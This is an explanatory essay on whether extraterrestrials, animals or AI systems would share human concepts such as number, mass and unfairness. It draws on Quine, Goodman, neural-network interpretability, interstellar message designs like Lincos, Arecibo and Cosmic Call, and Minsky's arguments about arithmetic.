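# Which human concepts would a nonhuman intelligence share?

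## What would it take for two minds to share a concept?

Philosophers, astronomers and computer scientists have asked which human concepts a nonhuman intelligence would share, whether it is an extraterrestrial, an animal or a machine. A mind has a concept if it can tell which things the concept applies to and draw inferences about them. A child who has the concept of a prime number can tell that 7 is prime and that 8, which is divisible by 2 and 4, is not. The child can also work out that seven marbles will not split evenly among three friends.

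An extraterrestrial would be the cleanest test, because it would have gotten none of its concepts from people. But nobody has met one, so the designers of interstellar messages had to guess what their readers would understand. Biologists can study animals directly, but animals share ancestors with humans and cannot explain what they mean. AI systems are the newest source of evidence and in some ways the best, because researchers can read every number inside one and can build another with different experience. However, the most capable ones learn from text that humans wrote. The question also has practical importance for AI, because people want to know whether a machine that is good at human mathematics and physics has also picked up human values.

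### Four degrees of sharing

"Sharing a concept" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. Three concepts illustrate the differences: prime number, mass (how strongly a body resists a change in its motion), and unfairness (such as paying one person half as much as another for the same work).

In the least demanding sense, two minds share a concept if they draw the same distinctions. Both separate 7, 11 and 13 from 8, 9 and 10, both rank a bowling ball above a beach ball for mass, and both judge it unfair to underpay a worker. This kind of sharing is the easiest to test, but two minds can agree on every case tested and still differ on others. A machine with a stored list of the 25 primes below 100 would pass any test that stayed below 100 and fail at 101. A mind that sorted things by weight would agree with one that sorted by mass until someone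 compared a bowling ball on the Moon with one on Earth. A mind that objected to all unequal pay would match human judgments of unfairness until it met a worker who was paid more than another for working twice the hours.

Two minds may also have a similar internal arrangement. The evidence on this comes mostly from neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. The weights start out random, and an automatic procedure, not a programmer, adjusts them slightly, example by example, using a set of examples called training data, until the network's outputs are close to the right ones. A language model is a neural network trained on text, and its basic task is to predict what comes next in a passage.

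When a network receives an input, such as a word or a photograph, its units respond with a pattern of activity. That pattern, written as a list of numbers (a vector), is the network's representation of the input. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) gives the example that the activity for "bicycle" should resemble the activity for "unicycle" more than the activity for "giraffe". Unit 12 in one network does not correspond to unit 12 in another, so researchers do not compare the numbers directly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to measure how similar the representations of different pairs of inputs are in one network, then check whether the other network has the same pattern of similarities. The Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they improve,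 is based on such comparisons.

For prime numbers, a similar arrangement would mean that both minds place 7 closer to 11 than to 8, whereas a mind interested only in size would place 7 next to 8. For mass, both would place a feather and an anvil far apart on some scale. Both would place unfairness closer to cheating than to misfortunes such as bad weather.

To find out whether a representation holds particular information, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the network's activity. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to tell the activity produced by pictures of cats from the activity produced by other pictures. If the probe does well, the activity contains information about cats, but the network may not use that information, because the probe only detects a correlation. A stronger test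 is to change the activity and see whether the network's behavior changes too. Chalmers cites an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found, with probes, that its activity encoded which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the pattern for a black piece on one square to the pattern for a white piece, the network chose moves that suited a white piece.

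Two minds share a concept more fully if they use it in the same explanations. The American philosopher Quine (1960) pointed out in *Word and Object* that nobody can teach a theoretical term such as "momentum" by pointing, as they can with "rabbit". Such terms get their meaning from their many links to other terms. Physicists defined momentum as mass times velocity, yet if one of them revised mechanics so that momentum no longer equalled mass times velocity, colleagues would probably think the theory had changed, not the meaning of the word. By this standard, a mind shares the human concept of mass if it uses one quantity to explain why a loaded cart is slow to start, why it is slow to stop and what happens when it hits another cart. The same standard applies to primes, which explain how every other whole number above 1 breaks down into factors, and to unfairness, which explains why an underpaid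 worker quits or why neighbours stop lending tools to a man who never lends his own.

A mind could explain a concept without caring about it. Whether the concept moves it as it moves us is a separate question, which a list of a machine's concepts would not answer. Chalmers notes that if a machine's concepts for killing and for humans are both active, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents that banks often refuse loans to some group, that could be a belief about the world or a goal. A goal in this sense need not involve feeling, since even a thermostat set to 70 degrees plausibly has one. Caring hardly matters to whether someone has the concept of a prime number. A mathematician may love primes and an accountant may not, but nobody concludes that the accountant lacks the concept. The same is largely true of mass. Philosophers disagree about unfairness,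 and some doubt that a person whom it never troubled could really grasp it. If a concept is an ability to sort things and draw inferences about them, such a person does have the concept, even without caring about unfairness.

The four degrees do not form a strict order. A small child may resent an unfair share of cake long before using the idea of fairness to explain anything, and two minds could explain the tides in the same way even if their internal workings were quite different.

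### Quine's "gavagai"

Quine argued that even if two minds drew exactly the same distinctions, this would not settle what the other mind's words are about. He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word out as a question, hears yes when a rabbit is in view and no when only an owl is, and writes down "rabbit". But the same answers fit "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage in a rabbit's life", because both are present wherever a rabbit is. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at these.

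Quine argued that a linguist can't settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or rabbit parts just by asking. Suppose she touches a rabbit's ear, then its foot, and asks, "Is this gavagai the same as that one?" A yes seems to rule out parts, because an ear is not a foot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains Quine's objection that she has assumed she knows the local phrase for "is the same as". If the phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker who talks of rabbit parts would also say yes. A translator can keep an odd translation of one word by adjusting the translations of others. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the test, but Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that even odder translations would fit the stronger test too.

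Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Noam Chomsky objected that the linguist faces only the ordinary problem of science, that any body of data fits more than one theory. Even on Chomsky's milder reading, it is hard to show that a concept is shared. A translator writes "rabbit" because she assumes that the speaker is, in Quine's words, "enough like us to have a brief general term for rabbits". Between humans, that assumption is probably right. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recounts psychologists' proposal that children start out assuming that a new word names a whole object and not one of its parts. With an extraterrestrial or a machine, the translator can't take such likeness for granted, because it is the thing in question. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares image-recognising networks in training with the linguist,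 because a network gets a picture and a label, and nothing in the pair determines which part or aspect of the picture the label covers.

Examining internal states may not be enough to settle whether two minds share a concept. Landau and Keren discuss a case from Fodor in which an internal state becomes active whenever a dog is in view and also, in bad light, when a horse is. The state could stand for dogs, with occasional mistakes, or for dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, with none. Two networks might both have such a state, with the same neighbouring states around it, and comparing their arrangements would not show which it stands for. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system does with the state, as the Othello experiment did on a small scale.

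Quine allowed an exception for the simplest logical words, which can be identified from behaviour alone. A word means "not" if adding it to a short sentence that speakers accept produces one they reject, and vice versa. A word means "and" if they accept the compound exactly when they accept both halves. Numbers do not obviously get the same exemption, because counting gavagais requires knowing what makes *one* gavagai, which the linguist doesn't know.

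### Goodman's "grue"

Quine's rival translations agree on every case that anyone could observe. In 1955 another American philosopher, Nelson Goodman, published a puzzle about rivals that agree only up to a date. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets it out, pick a future time *t*, say the start of 2030, and define a new word. A thing is "grue" if

- someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or
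- nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.

If every emerald anyone has examined so far is green, then every one of them is also grue, and those observations support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". Yet the two generalisations conflict over an emerald first examined in 2030, which will be blue if all emeralds are grue and green if all emeralds are green.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before *t* and green if not. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before *t*, bleen afterwards", so for that speaker the definition of "green" mentions a date. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that appeals to simplicity run into the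 same difficulty, because on Goodman's view what counts as simple depends on the language one starts from.

Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have a long record of making predictions with "green" and none with "grue". That may well describe how humans choose, but it gives an extraterrestrial with other habits no reason to choose the same way. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses a stronger version, in which evolution shaped human perception to respond to some properties and not others, so people have some reason, though not proof, to trust the categories that seem natural to them. Creatures with a similar evolutionary past might then end up with similar categories. Machines have no such past, and the same paper describes neural networks that rely on image features that humans find incomprehensible.

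The languages of green and grue are perfectly symmetrical only if we talk about nothing but emeralds and dates. Someone who also studies light, and who thinks all emeralds are grue, has to explain why the emeralds nobody examined before the cutoff date reflect a different wavelength, and would have to rewrite much of optics to make that look natural. A concept that must work in many explanations has fewer rivals than one that only sorts stones, but it may still have some. Weight can substitute for mass, or inequality for unfairness, in the way grue substitutes for green. The substitute fits every familiar case but differs from the original in some unfamiliar ones. A machine that has agreed with people about unfairness a thousand times may therefore have been tracking something else, such as inequality.

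### Where a likeness comes from

When two minds share a concept even though they could have formed different ones, something caused the agreement. The world may have a structure that leads any learner toward that concept. The two minds may face a common task that rewards the same distinctions. Or they may have acquired the concept from a common source.

Three machines might all tell primes from other numbers, and get the same marks in a test, but do it in different ways. The first arranges pebbles into rectangles, and finds that 12 pebbles make three rows of four while 7, 11 or 13 only go in a single row. The second sends out a signal at regular intervals and must avoid clashing with a rival on a shorter cycle. It settles on prime intervals, because a prime has no factor above 1 in common with any smaller number. Against a rival on a cycle of 9 steps, an interval of 12 leads to a clash every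 36 steps, while an interval of 11 leads to one only every 99. The third is a language model with arithmetic textbooks in its training data. Extraterrestrials presumably have pebbles and may have rivals, but they certainly don't have those textbooks, so only the first two machines are evidence about them.

Those two machines' similarity to human mathematicians is independent convergence, meaning that neither mind got the concept from the other or from a shared source. (The line between world and task is blurry here, since the signalling task rewards primes only because of how numbers divide, but similarity from either counts as independent convergence.) The language model's similarity is inherited. It needn't be shallow, since the model might reason about primes far better than the pebble machine, but its agreement with humans can't show whether the concept would arise without them. The same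 network might have found primes unaided. To find out, someone would have to train it from scratch on data without the arithmetic and see whether the ability reappeared.

When two minds share a concept, it is easy to overlook that they may have acquired it from a common source. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that people with no common schooling still group similar experiences under the same concept, and that one person can convey a concept such as "avocado" to another with very little communication because they share a world. The structure of that world must explain part of the agreement, but those people also have the same kind of eyes, hands and appetites, inherited from the same ancestors, and a chimpanzee shares much of that inheritance. Photographs also carry a human influence, since people decide what is worth photographing. And two language models can agree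 about unfairness without either copying the other, because their training data included the same books.

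## What did the designers of interstellar messages assume?

Anyone who writes to extraterrestrials has to assume that they have independently arrived at some of the concepts we use. The writer must start from these shared concepts and build everything else on them, without knowing who the reader is. According to Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part I*, the British scientist Lancelot Hogben started with number in Astraglossa, his 1952 scheme for radio signals. Eight years later Hans Freudenthal, a mathematician at the University of Utrecht, published a far more ambitious language called Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*. Lentink (2025), in *The Cosmic Language*, argues that Freudenthal had several aims, including some in mathematics teaching and formal linguistics. But Freudenthal worked out the lessons in enough detail that we can check, step by step, what a receiver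 would need to know or guess.

### A first lesson in Lincos

Freudenthal explained in *Towards a Cosmic Language* (1980) that he assumed his receivers would resemble humans in their mental faculties, though not necessarily in their bodies. He expected them to recognise the signals as a language, try to decode them, and understand without explanation that a longer pause marks a bigger break. He began with numbers because a radio signal cannot show a rabbit or a stone, but it can show the number four with four pulses.

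His first idea for teaching addition failed because the examples could be read in two ways. Suppose the sender transmits four pulses, the unknown word POF, two pulses, the unknown word RIK, and six pulses. A human reader takes this as "4 plus 2 equals 6". But POF could mean "equals" and RIK could mean "subtracted from", which gives "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". More examples of the same kind would not help, because whenever *a* + *b* = *c*, *a* = *c* − *b* is also true. Similarly, every sighting that fits Quine's "rabbit" also fits his "undetached part of a rabbit".

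To remedy this, Freudenthal put only one doubtful word in each sentence. Here is a short lesson in his style, using the same two invented words.

| The sender transmits | The receiver must infer |
|---|---|
| •••• RIK ••••, then •• RIK ••, and more of the same | Each group of pulses stands for a number. RIK is not a number but a word that relates two numbers, and it means "equals". |
| •••• POF •• RIK ••••••, then •• POF • RIK ••• | RIK still means "equals", so POF means "plus". It will go on meaning "plus" with numbers that have not come up yet. |
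| ••••• RIK followed by a new signal, which then replaces the five pulses | The new signal is a numeral, a shorter way to write five. |
| 3 + 7 = 7 + 3, then 3 + 11 = 11 + 3, then 3 + A = A + 3 | A is not one more numeral. It stands for any number at all. |

A receiver could misread even this careful version. After the opening line, it might think RIK means "here is a copy". The additions fit that reading too, since six pulses are four pulses and two pulses run together. Only the numeral rules it out, because the numeral is not a copy of five pulses. In the last line, the receiver could take A for a numeral it had missed, and the equation would still be true.

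Latronico (2008), in *Communication Against Logical Form*, points out that examples of "equals" with the numbers one to five do not strictly entitle anyone to use it with six. The receiver has to work out what the sender meant and generalise accordingly. Goodman devised "grue" to show that the examples do not force this choice. Freudenthal relied on the receiver finding the same generalisations natural as humans do.

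Bassi (1992), in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*, explains that Freudenthal names a set, such as the prime numbers, only after showing the receiver things that belong to it and things that don't. Freudenthal uses fractions whose digits repeat forever to introduce the term "and so on", which he called the key to all mathematics.

Time is the only other thing that Lincos can show directly. The sender transmits an unknown word DUR, a long dash, "equals", another unknown word SEC, and a number, then repeats the pattern with dashes of different lengths. The receiver should notice that the number is always proportional to the length of the dash, and conclude that DUR means duration and SEC is a unit of time. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part II* adds that Freudenthal would repeat the lesson at different wavelengths to show that the number doesn't depend on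 wavelength. A clock then ticks in the background for the rest of the course, which lets the sender refer to past events by their time.

### Teaching good and bad by radio play

The next chapter is about human behaviour. Freudenthal had no words yet for bodies or places, so he wrote a sort of radio play set in a classroom, where the characters only talk, almost always about mathematics. In an example that Bassi reproduces, a character called Ha asks Hb for the *x* such that 4*x* = 10. Ha replies "Mal" to Hb's first two answers, 10/4 and 1/4, and "Ben" to the third, 5/2.

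The receiver has to work out that Ha and Hb are beings rather than numbers, that one is speaking to the other, and that the sender is acting out a conversation for the receiver's benefit. It also has to work out that "Ben" and "Mal" mean something like "good" and "bad", and not the more obvious "true" and "false". Ha rejects 10/4, which is a true answer, because Hb has not reduced the fraction to its lowest terms.

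In a purer case that Latronico discusses, Ha asks how much 100 + 1 is, and Hb replies that it is 100 + 1. Ha says that this is true but that it was "Mal" (bad) to say it. "Mal" later covers unclear answers and interruptions as well. Latronico argues that all of these, like falsehoods, break the rules of cooperative conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice set out some years after Lincos appeared. People expect each other to be truthful, informative, clear and relevant. A receiver who already had these expectations could match "Mal" to breaches of them, but one whose species exchanged information in some other way, say by copying memories whole, would see a list of unrelated offences.

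Freudenthal's later dialogues are more ambitious. Two characters promise each other to do something, and a third states that they are "obliged" to do it. A character may bluntly tell another what he wants done, but a request is considered more polite. Characters gamble, and in a three-player game two of them team up against the third, who tries to buy one of them off. When Ha asks Ho to forget an overheard remark, Ho answers that it is hard to forget something on purpose.

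Such scenes probably could not teach the idea of obligation to someone who had never had one. If every character who promises to do something then does it, the receiver could take "obliged" to mean "about to". Adding a character who breaks a promise and hears "Mal" would show only that others disapprove, and the receiver has already heard "Mal" applied to an unreduced fraction. The receiver would need some idea of why people rely on promises to see that breaking one is a different sort of failing from untidy arithmetic. Even a receiver who learned to sort good acts from bad ones perfectly might not care about the difference.

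At first, a character in Freudenthal's message "knows" something if another character has told him. Then the character Hb knows about a noise that nobody told him about, and explains that he "perceived" it. Latronico observes that this contradicts everything the receiver has learned about "know" so far. A strictly logical receiver would mark the sentence as false. Freudenthal needed a receiver who would assume that the sender was honest and had something new to say, and would then widen the earlier definition.

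Critics disagree about how much a receiver could learn from Lincos. Latronico concludes that it is only a vocabulary, a set of names for things the receiver must already understand. Bassi thinks that receivers could learn a good deal of mathematics, and even some rules of behaviour, once they agreed with the sender on the fundamentals. Bassi seems right about concepts that can be built from simpler ones. For example, someone who can divide could learn from Lincos what a prime is. But Latronico's description fits the part of the course on conversation better, because conversation is not built from arithmetic. Shells and Pebbles reports that Lentink makes the same point about the mathematics by comparing Freudenthal with a schoolteacher. A schoolteacher uses a shared language to teach pupils mathematics they lack, whereas Freudenthal expected his pupils to know the mathematics already but not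 the language.

### Space, motion and mass

The characters first get bodies and positions in space in the fourth chapter. Ha and Hi perceive the same event at different times, and a message from one takes time to reach the other. Freudenthal defines the distance between them as proportional to that delay. He conveys the length of a metre using the speed of light and then, more precisely, the wavelengths that hydrogen atoms emit, which a receiver could measure for itself.

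Freudenthal introduces mass through a character who remarks that one of two objects of the same size is harder to carry. That remark alone fits weight as well as mass. He then describes a collision and explains it by the laws of elastic collision, which don't involve weight. Later he states Newton's law of gravitation, which the receiver is supposed to compare with "the law of his own Newton". This is good teaching because each new use of the word rules out some wrong readings, but it assumes that the receiver's physicists divided up the phenomena as ours did, with one quantity that appears in both collisions and gravitation.

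### Pictures made of pulses

Other designers hoped to avoid much of this by sending pictures. The American cryptologist Lambros Callimahos wrote that most people who had studied Lincos found it too difficult. In *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1965), he described an alternative, a string of 1,271 ones and zeros that the engineer Bernard Oliver had created after a 1961 meeting on the subject at Green Bank, West Virginia.

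To decode the message, a receiver counts the digits and notices that 1,271 is 31 × 41. Apart from a single long line, the digits can therefore fill only two rectangles: 41 rows of 31 or 31 rows of 41. The first looks random, but the second forms a picture. Two upright figures stand in the middle. A sun and eight planets run down the left side, and one figure points at the fourth planet. Hydrogen, carbon and oxygen atoms appear along the top. A wavy line leads from the third planet to a fish, and Callimahos inferred from this that the senders had visited a world covered in water.

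Beside one figure is a bracket with the number eleven but no unit. The only length that sender and receiver both know is the wavelength of the signal, so Callimahos multiplied eleven by 21 centimetres and calculated that the senders were about seven and a half feet tall. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, supposed that the same picture had arrived at a wavelength of 10 centimetres and got 110 centimetres. Callimahos also took an extra dot beside each numeral as a marker, while Freitas read it as part of an unfamiliar binary code, but both got eleven.

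A receiver of such a picture has to share at least four things with the sender:

- Factors. Designers use primes to leave few possible rectangles. Strictly, the receiver doesn't need the concept of a prime, because it could try every row length until a pattern showed up.
- A rectangular grid, filled row by row. Freitas suggests that a species whose screens scanned in a spiral might send 1,429 digits, a prime number, and wonders whether humans would ever guess what to do with them.
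- Sight, or an equivalent. Callimahos assumed that all higher forms of life have it. Freitas imagines intelligent dolphins who turn radio waves into sound and can make nothing of the result.
- Pictorial convention. An outline has to stand for a solid body, a row of dots for planets in order, and an outstretched arm for pointing. Freitas cites the psychologist Jan Deregowski, who reported that even people from different human cultures interpret the same picture differently.

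The astronomer Frank Drake had tried something similar on human readers. He composed a picture of 551 digits (19 × 29) that included a human, the solar system, and carbon and oxygen atoms. According to Science Focus' *Alien contact*, he posted it to the nine others who had attended the Green Bank meeting, with a note asking what it meant. Only Oliver replied. He had decoded the picture and answered by sending a binary drawing of a martini glass with an olive, as Drake's daughter Nadia recounts in Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth’s First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50*.

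One success in nine is hard to interpret, since some of the other readers may have been busy or uninterested. But the test was about as easy as one could devise. The readers were human, worked in Drake's field or one close to it, had recently spent days discussing this problem, and knew that the digits meant something.

On 16 November 1974 Drake sent a bigger picture from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico toward M13, a star cluster some 25,000 light years away. The transmission lasted about three minutes and contained 1,679 digits, which fill a grid of 23 by 73. The picture shows the counting numbers, the chemistry and double helix of DNA, a human figure, the solar system and the telescope itself. A graduate student, Richard Isaacman, suggested moving the Earth out of line with the other planets to indicate that it is our home. This works only if readers take a displaced dot to mean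 "here" and not, say, a planet with an odd orbit.

### Cosmic Call, from arithmetic to questions

In 1999 a 70-metre dish in Crimea sent a message called Cosmic Call to four nearby stars, and in 2003 it sent a shortened version to five more. Two Canadians, Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas, wrote the primer, which teaches the receiver how to read the message. In ThinkQuest's *Lincos with Dr. Yvan Dutil*, Dutil said they combined diagrams with logic in the style of Lincos, though he admitted that diagrams can carry cultural bias.

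The primer has 23 square pages, which Smithsonian magazine's *Annotated Cosmic Call Primer* explains one by one. Page 1 shows each of the first numbers as dots, in binary and as a symbol, with equals signs between them, and then lists the primes up to 89. Arithmetic, algebra and geometry follow. Page 6 introduces the hydrogen atom and gives the proton's mass as 1,836 times the electron's. This ratio was a good choice because it is the same in any units. The next pages define the kilogram, metre and second and describe the Sun, Earth and Moon. Later pages show a man and a woman, the building blocks of DNA, a cell and a map of the Earth.

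The last page consists of questions. The algebra page introduced a sign that means "find the unknown", as in "find *x* if *x* + 2 = 3". The designers put that sign next to a symbol for "you" and the symbol for mass, age, ocean or mathematics, so that the receiver should read "What is your mass?" or "Tell us about your mathematics". Freudenthal had built his questions the same way.

People find the start of the primer much easier than the end. Nemiroff and Bonnell (2009), in *A Cosmic Call to Nearby Stars*, remark that the first page is easier for puzzle solvers than the Arecibo picture because it contains only numbers. Dominus (2015), in the commentary *A message to the aliens*, thought the page of questions was vague and confused. The designers introduced the symbol for "you" on page 21 by drawing it at the far end of a radio beam, but Dominus was "still in the dark" about what it meant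 even after studying the questions that use it.

### When one early mistake spoils the rest

Each lesson in Freudenthal's Lincos uses words from earlier ones. *Communicating with the other* (Vakoch, 2015) describes a recurrent criticism of Lincos, that an ambiguity at one point may make everything after it unintelligible. Vakoch is particularly concerned that Freudenthal relies on ideas related to infinity, such as "and so on", near the start. A receiver who misunderstood "and so on" would have trouble before reaching the first word about time or people.

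Freudenthal's book teaches about two hundred words besides the purely mathematical and logical ones. Suppose a receiver has a 99 percent chance of getting each word right, and one mistake ruins everything after it. The chance of reaching the end is then 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. If the sender teaches every word in two independent ways, and either is enough, the chance of missing a given word falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, and the chance of reaching the end rises to about 98 percent.

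Designers have responded to the criticism with redundancy of this kind, some of it to protect against noise and some against misreading. Noise is the easier problem. Dutil and Dumas (2001), in *Error Correction Scheme in Active Seti*, complain that losing a single digit could make the Arecibo picture unreadable. The picture has 1,679 digits, and the factors 23 × 73 give the dimensions of its grid, but 1,678 is 2 × 839, which doesn't suggest the right grid. Dutil and Dumas therefore marked the beginning and end of every line and drew a frame around each page. They still gave the pages prime dimensions, but mostly because they liked the look of it. Any two of their symbols differ in at least 7 of 35 squares, so a reader can recognise a symbol with three squares wrong.

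A perfectly received message can still be misread, so the designers gave receivers several ways to work out or check its meaning. They wrote Pythagoras's theorem once with exponents and once with multiplication signs, in case the receiver had not understood exponents. Receivers can use the digits of pi to confirm their reading of the numerals, and can compare the masses given for the Sun and Jupiter with their own measurements.

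A mistake in the primer shows how defining a unit more than once can help a receiver catch errors. Dominus found that the line defining the kilogram by counting carbon atoms made it ten times too small. The next three lines give the masses of the proton, neutron and electron in kilograms, and these imply the correct value. A careful receiver would notice the conflict, which a single definition would not have revealed. These lines alone might not settle which definition to trust, but the primer's estimate of the Sun's mass in kilograms could. Plus reports that a Dutch programmer named Paul Houx found another error, the wrong symbol for "equals", which appears twice on the geometry page.

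But conveying a meaning in several ways helps only if those ways don't all depend on the same assumption. The primer's graphs have arrows on their axes, and critics of an earlier space message had objected that arrows come from hunting with bows and might mean nothing to others. Dominus doubts that any species could be unfamiliar with pointed projectiles, but he could not work out what some of the primer's arrows were for. If a receiver doesn't know that an arrow indicates a direction, adding more arrows won't help. Similarly, Freudenthal could not have helped a receiver who did not know what a dialogue was by adding more dialogues to Lincos.

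In a letter to Freudenthal, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg asked whether one could simply transmit the English text of the book on Lincos. He reasoned that so much text would be redundant enough to leave a skilled reader only one consistent interpretation. Quine would have denied that any amount of text could do that. But understanding the message would at least not depend on interpreting its opening correctly, because a reader could start anywhere and revise a bad guess later.

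### From number to conduct

The order of topics in these messages effectively ranks concepts by how widely the designers expected others to share them. Astraglossa, Lincos, the Arecibo picture and Cosmic Call all start with number. Cosmic Call then covers physics and chemistry, the solar system, and human bodies and cells, in that order.

The ranking also reflects what a radio signal can demonstrate. Latronico argues that mathematics comes first in Lincos because pulses can exhibit numbers, not because mathematics is universal. The medium also explains why Freudenthal taught promises before mass. His characters could talk before he had introduced space, although more species have surely dealt with heavy objects than with promises. Vakoch instead proposes introducing three-dimensional space and motion first, then using them as the foundation for describing human behaviour.

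Most designers stopped when they reached conduct. Freudenthal planned a second chapter on behaviour but apparently never wrote it. Others have since proposed messages about altruism, but the Cosmic Call primer has no symbols for "good", "bad" or "promise", though it has symbols for the gravitational constant and the four bases of DNA. On its last page, Dutil and Dumas ask the receivers about their mathematics, biology and oceans, but they could not ask how the receivers treat one another because the primer teaches no words for it.

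## Would any intelligence arrive at our arithmetic?

Most designers of interstellar messages began with numbers because they expected the reader to know them already. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought they were right and tried to explain why. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that extraterrestrials would think enough like us to hold a conversation if they wanted to. He admitted that his arguments were weak, but they are unusually specific about how two unrelated minds could arrive at the same arithmetic.

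### Why simple processes tend to coincide

The main argument has four steps:

1. Minds develop by searching through possible processes, and any such search reaches simple processes long before complicated ones.
2. If two simple processes give similar results, the results are usually identical.
3. Counting is a simple process, and anything that resembles it without being identical is far more complicated.
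4. So an evolving mind will come across counting, in exactly our form, before it comes across any substitute.

Minsky called the second step the sparseness principle. He reasoned that a small set of rules can have endless consequences, but the number of such sets is limited. Most imaginable worlds therefore don't follow from any small set of rules, and changing a detail of a world that does will probably produce one of these.

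He illustrated this by trying to alter arithmetic. Suppose we leave out the number 4. Then 2 + 2 needs a new answer, say 5, which makes 5, 7 and 9 even numbers. Now 5 + 5 needs a new answer too. By the time all the sums work again, 5 behaves just as 4 used to, and only the names have changed.

Suppose that 139 and 145 are the same number. Subtracting 139 from both makes 0 the same as 6, so 4 + 5 is 3. Minsky thought such systems were useless for keeping track of real things. That seems too strong, since the days of the week work this way, with 7 in place of 6, and a creature that lived by the tides might count in cycles first. But a cycle never produces a new number, so Minsky's claim is safer if it covers only processes that produce an endless chain of different things.

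Minsky said that anything resembling arithmetic would be either identical to it or "unthinkably complicated", and mathematicians have proved something close to this. Richard Dedekind studied collections that have a first item and in which every item has exactly one successor, no two items share a successor, the first item is not a successor, and every item can be reached from the first in a finite number of steps. He showed in 1888 that any two such collections match perfectly when we pair their first items, then their successors, and so on. Other systems obey the usual axioms of arithmetic but contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no computer program could do addition in any of these systems, so they fit Minsky's second description well.

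Another of Minsky's examples is less convincing. As a schoolboy he tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of two, and he later concluded that no such numbers exist. But they can be built from three directions at 120 degrees to one another, where one step in each direction leads back to the start and signs are multiplied by adding their angles. The ordinary rules for adding and multiplying all hold. The resulting numbers are part of the complex numbers, which mathematicians had already found by another route, so the example may still support Minsky's argument.

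### A census of small machines

Minsky also had some experimental evidence, from work with his student Daniel Bobrow on Turing machines, the minimal computers Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine moves along a tape divided into squares, and a table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which internal state it enters next. Minsky and Bobrow worked through the possible tables, starting with the smallest.

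Among the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all kept lengthening a string of symbols, one symbol at a time. Minsky called them A-machines and regarded them as the seeds of arithmetic. He inferred that a brain would find many A-machines before it found one B-machine, his name for a process that resembles counting but differs from it.

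*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger census. To find how long a machine with five states and two symbols can run on a blank tape before it stops, the researchers had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. They estimate that about 80 percent repeat one pattern forever while moving along the tape. The simplest machine of this kind writes a 1, moves right and does the same again. This is very close to Minsky's description of an A-machine, so a machine can qualify as one by doing very little.

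Other machines in the census write out successive numbers in a proper notation. Some count in base 2, some in base 3, and some in "base Fibonacci", where the positions from right to left stand for 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, so that 17, which is 13 + 3 + 1, becomes 100101. Nobody designed these machines, and they support Minsky's argument because a binary counter and a Fibonacci counter write 17 differently but both follow it with 18.

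But Minsky's finding that every interesting machine does the same thing has not held up. One five-state machine runs for more than 10^51 steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. Blanchard and colleagues describe a six-state machine they call Antihydra. Its behavior depends on a sequence that starts at 8, in which each even number *x* is followed by 3*x*/2 and each odd number by (3*x* − 1)/2, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra stops only if, at some point in the sequence, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones, and as of 2025 nobody had been able to prove that this never happens. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram reports more generally, in *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, that programs small enough to list one by one very often behave in rich and complex ways. These results are compatible with Minsky's argument, which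 requires only that counting appear early and often.

A more serious worry is that the experiment may have favored counting from the start. Turing arrived at his machine by analysing how a person calculates on squared paper, one symbol at a time. Adding one more mark is about the easiest thing a machine can do on a tape divided into squares, but it might not be in a medium without squares. The choice of machine provably makes only a limited difference, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length. That added length hardly matters for long programs, but Minsky's argument is about the very shortest ones, where it could change which process a search finds first.

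An A-machine doesn't have the concept of number. It can't tell 7 from 8 or infer anything from the difference. Minsky doesn't explain how a mind gets from a process that counts to an idea of what it is counting.

### What limited resources require

Minsky's second principle, which he called economics, starts from the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. He argued that any intelligence must therefore develop symbols for objects, causes and goals.

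The argument for objects is that a mind can learn only if it recognises that a new situation resembles an old one. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2^50) possible subsets of features, and no two scenes match in all of them. A mind that took in each scene whole would never see the same thing twice, so it has to divide the scene into parts that stay fairly stable. Causes are the features that help it predict the effects of its actions. Goals let it divide its time, because it can replace a hard problem with several easier ones. Minsky took this idea from the General Problem Solver, a theory that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. He could not prove that every intelligence must work this way, but he knew of no other idea as powerful.

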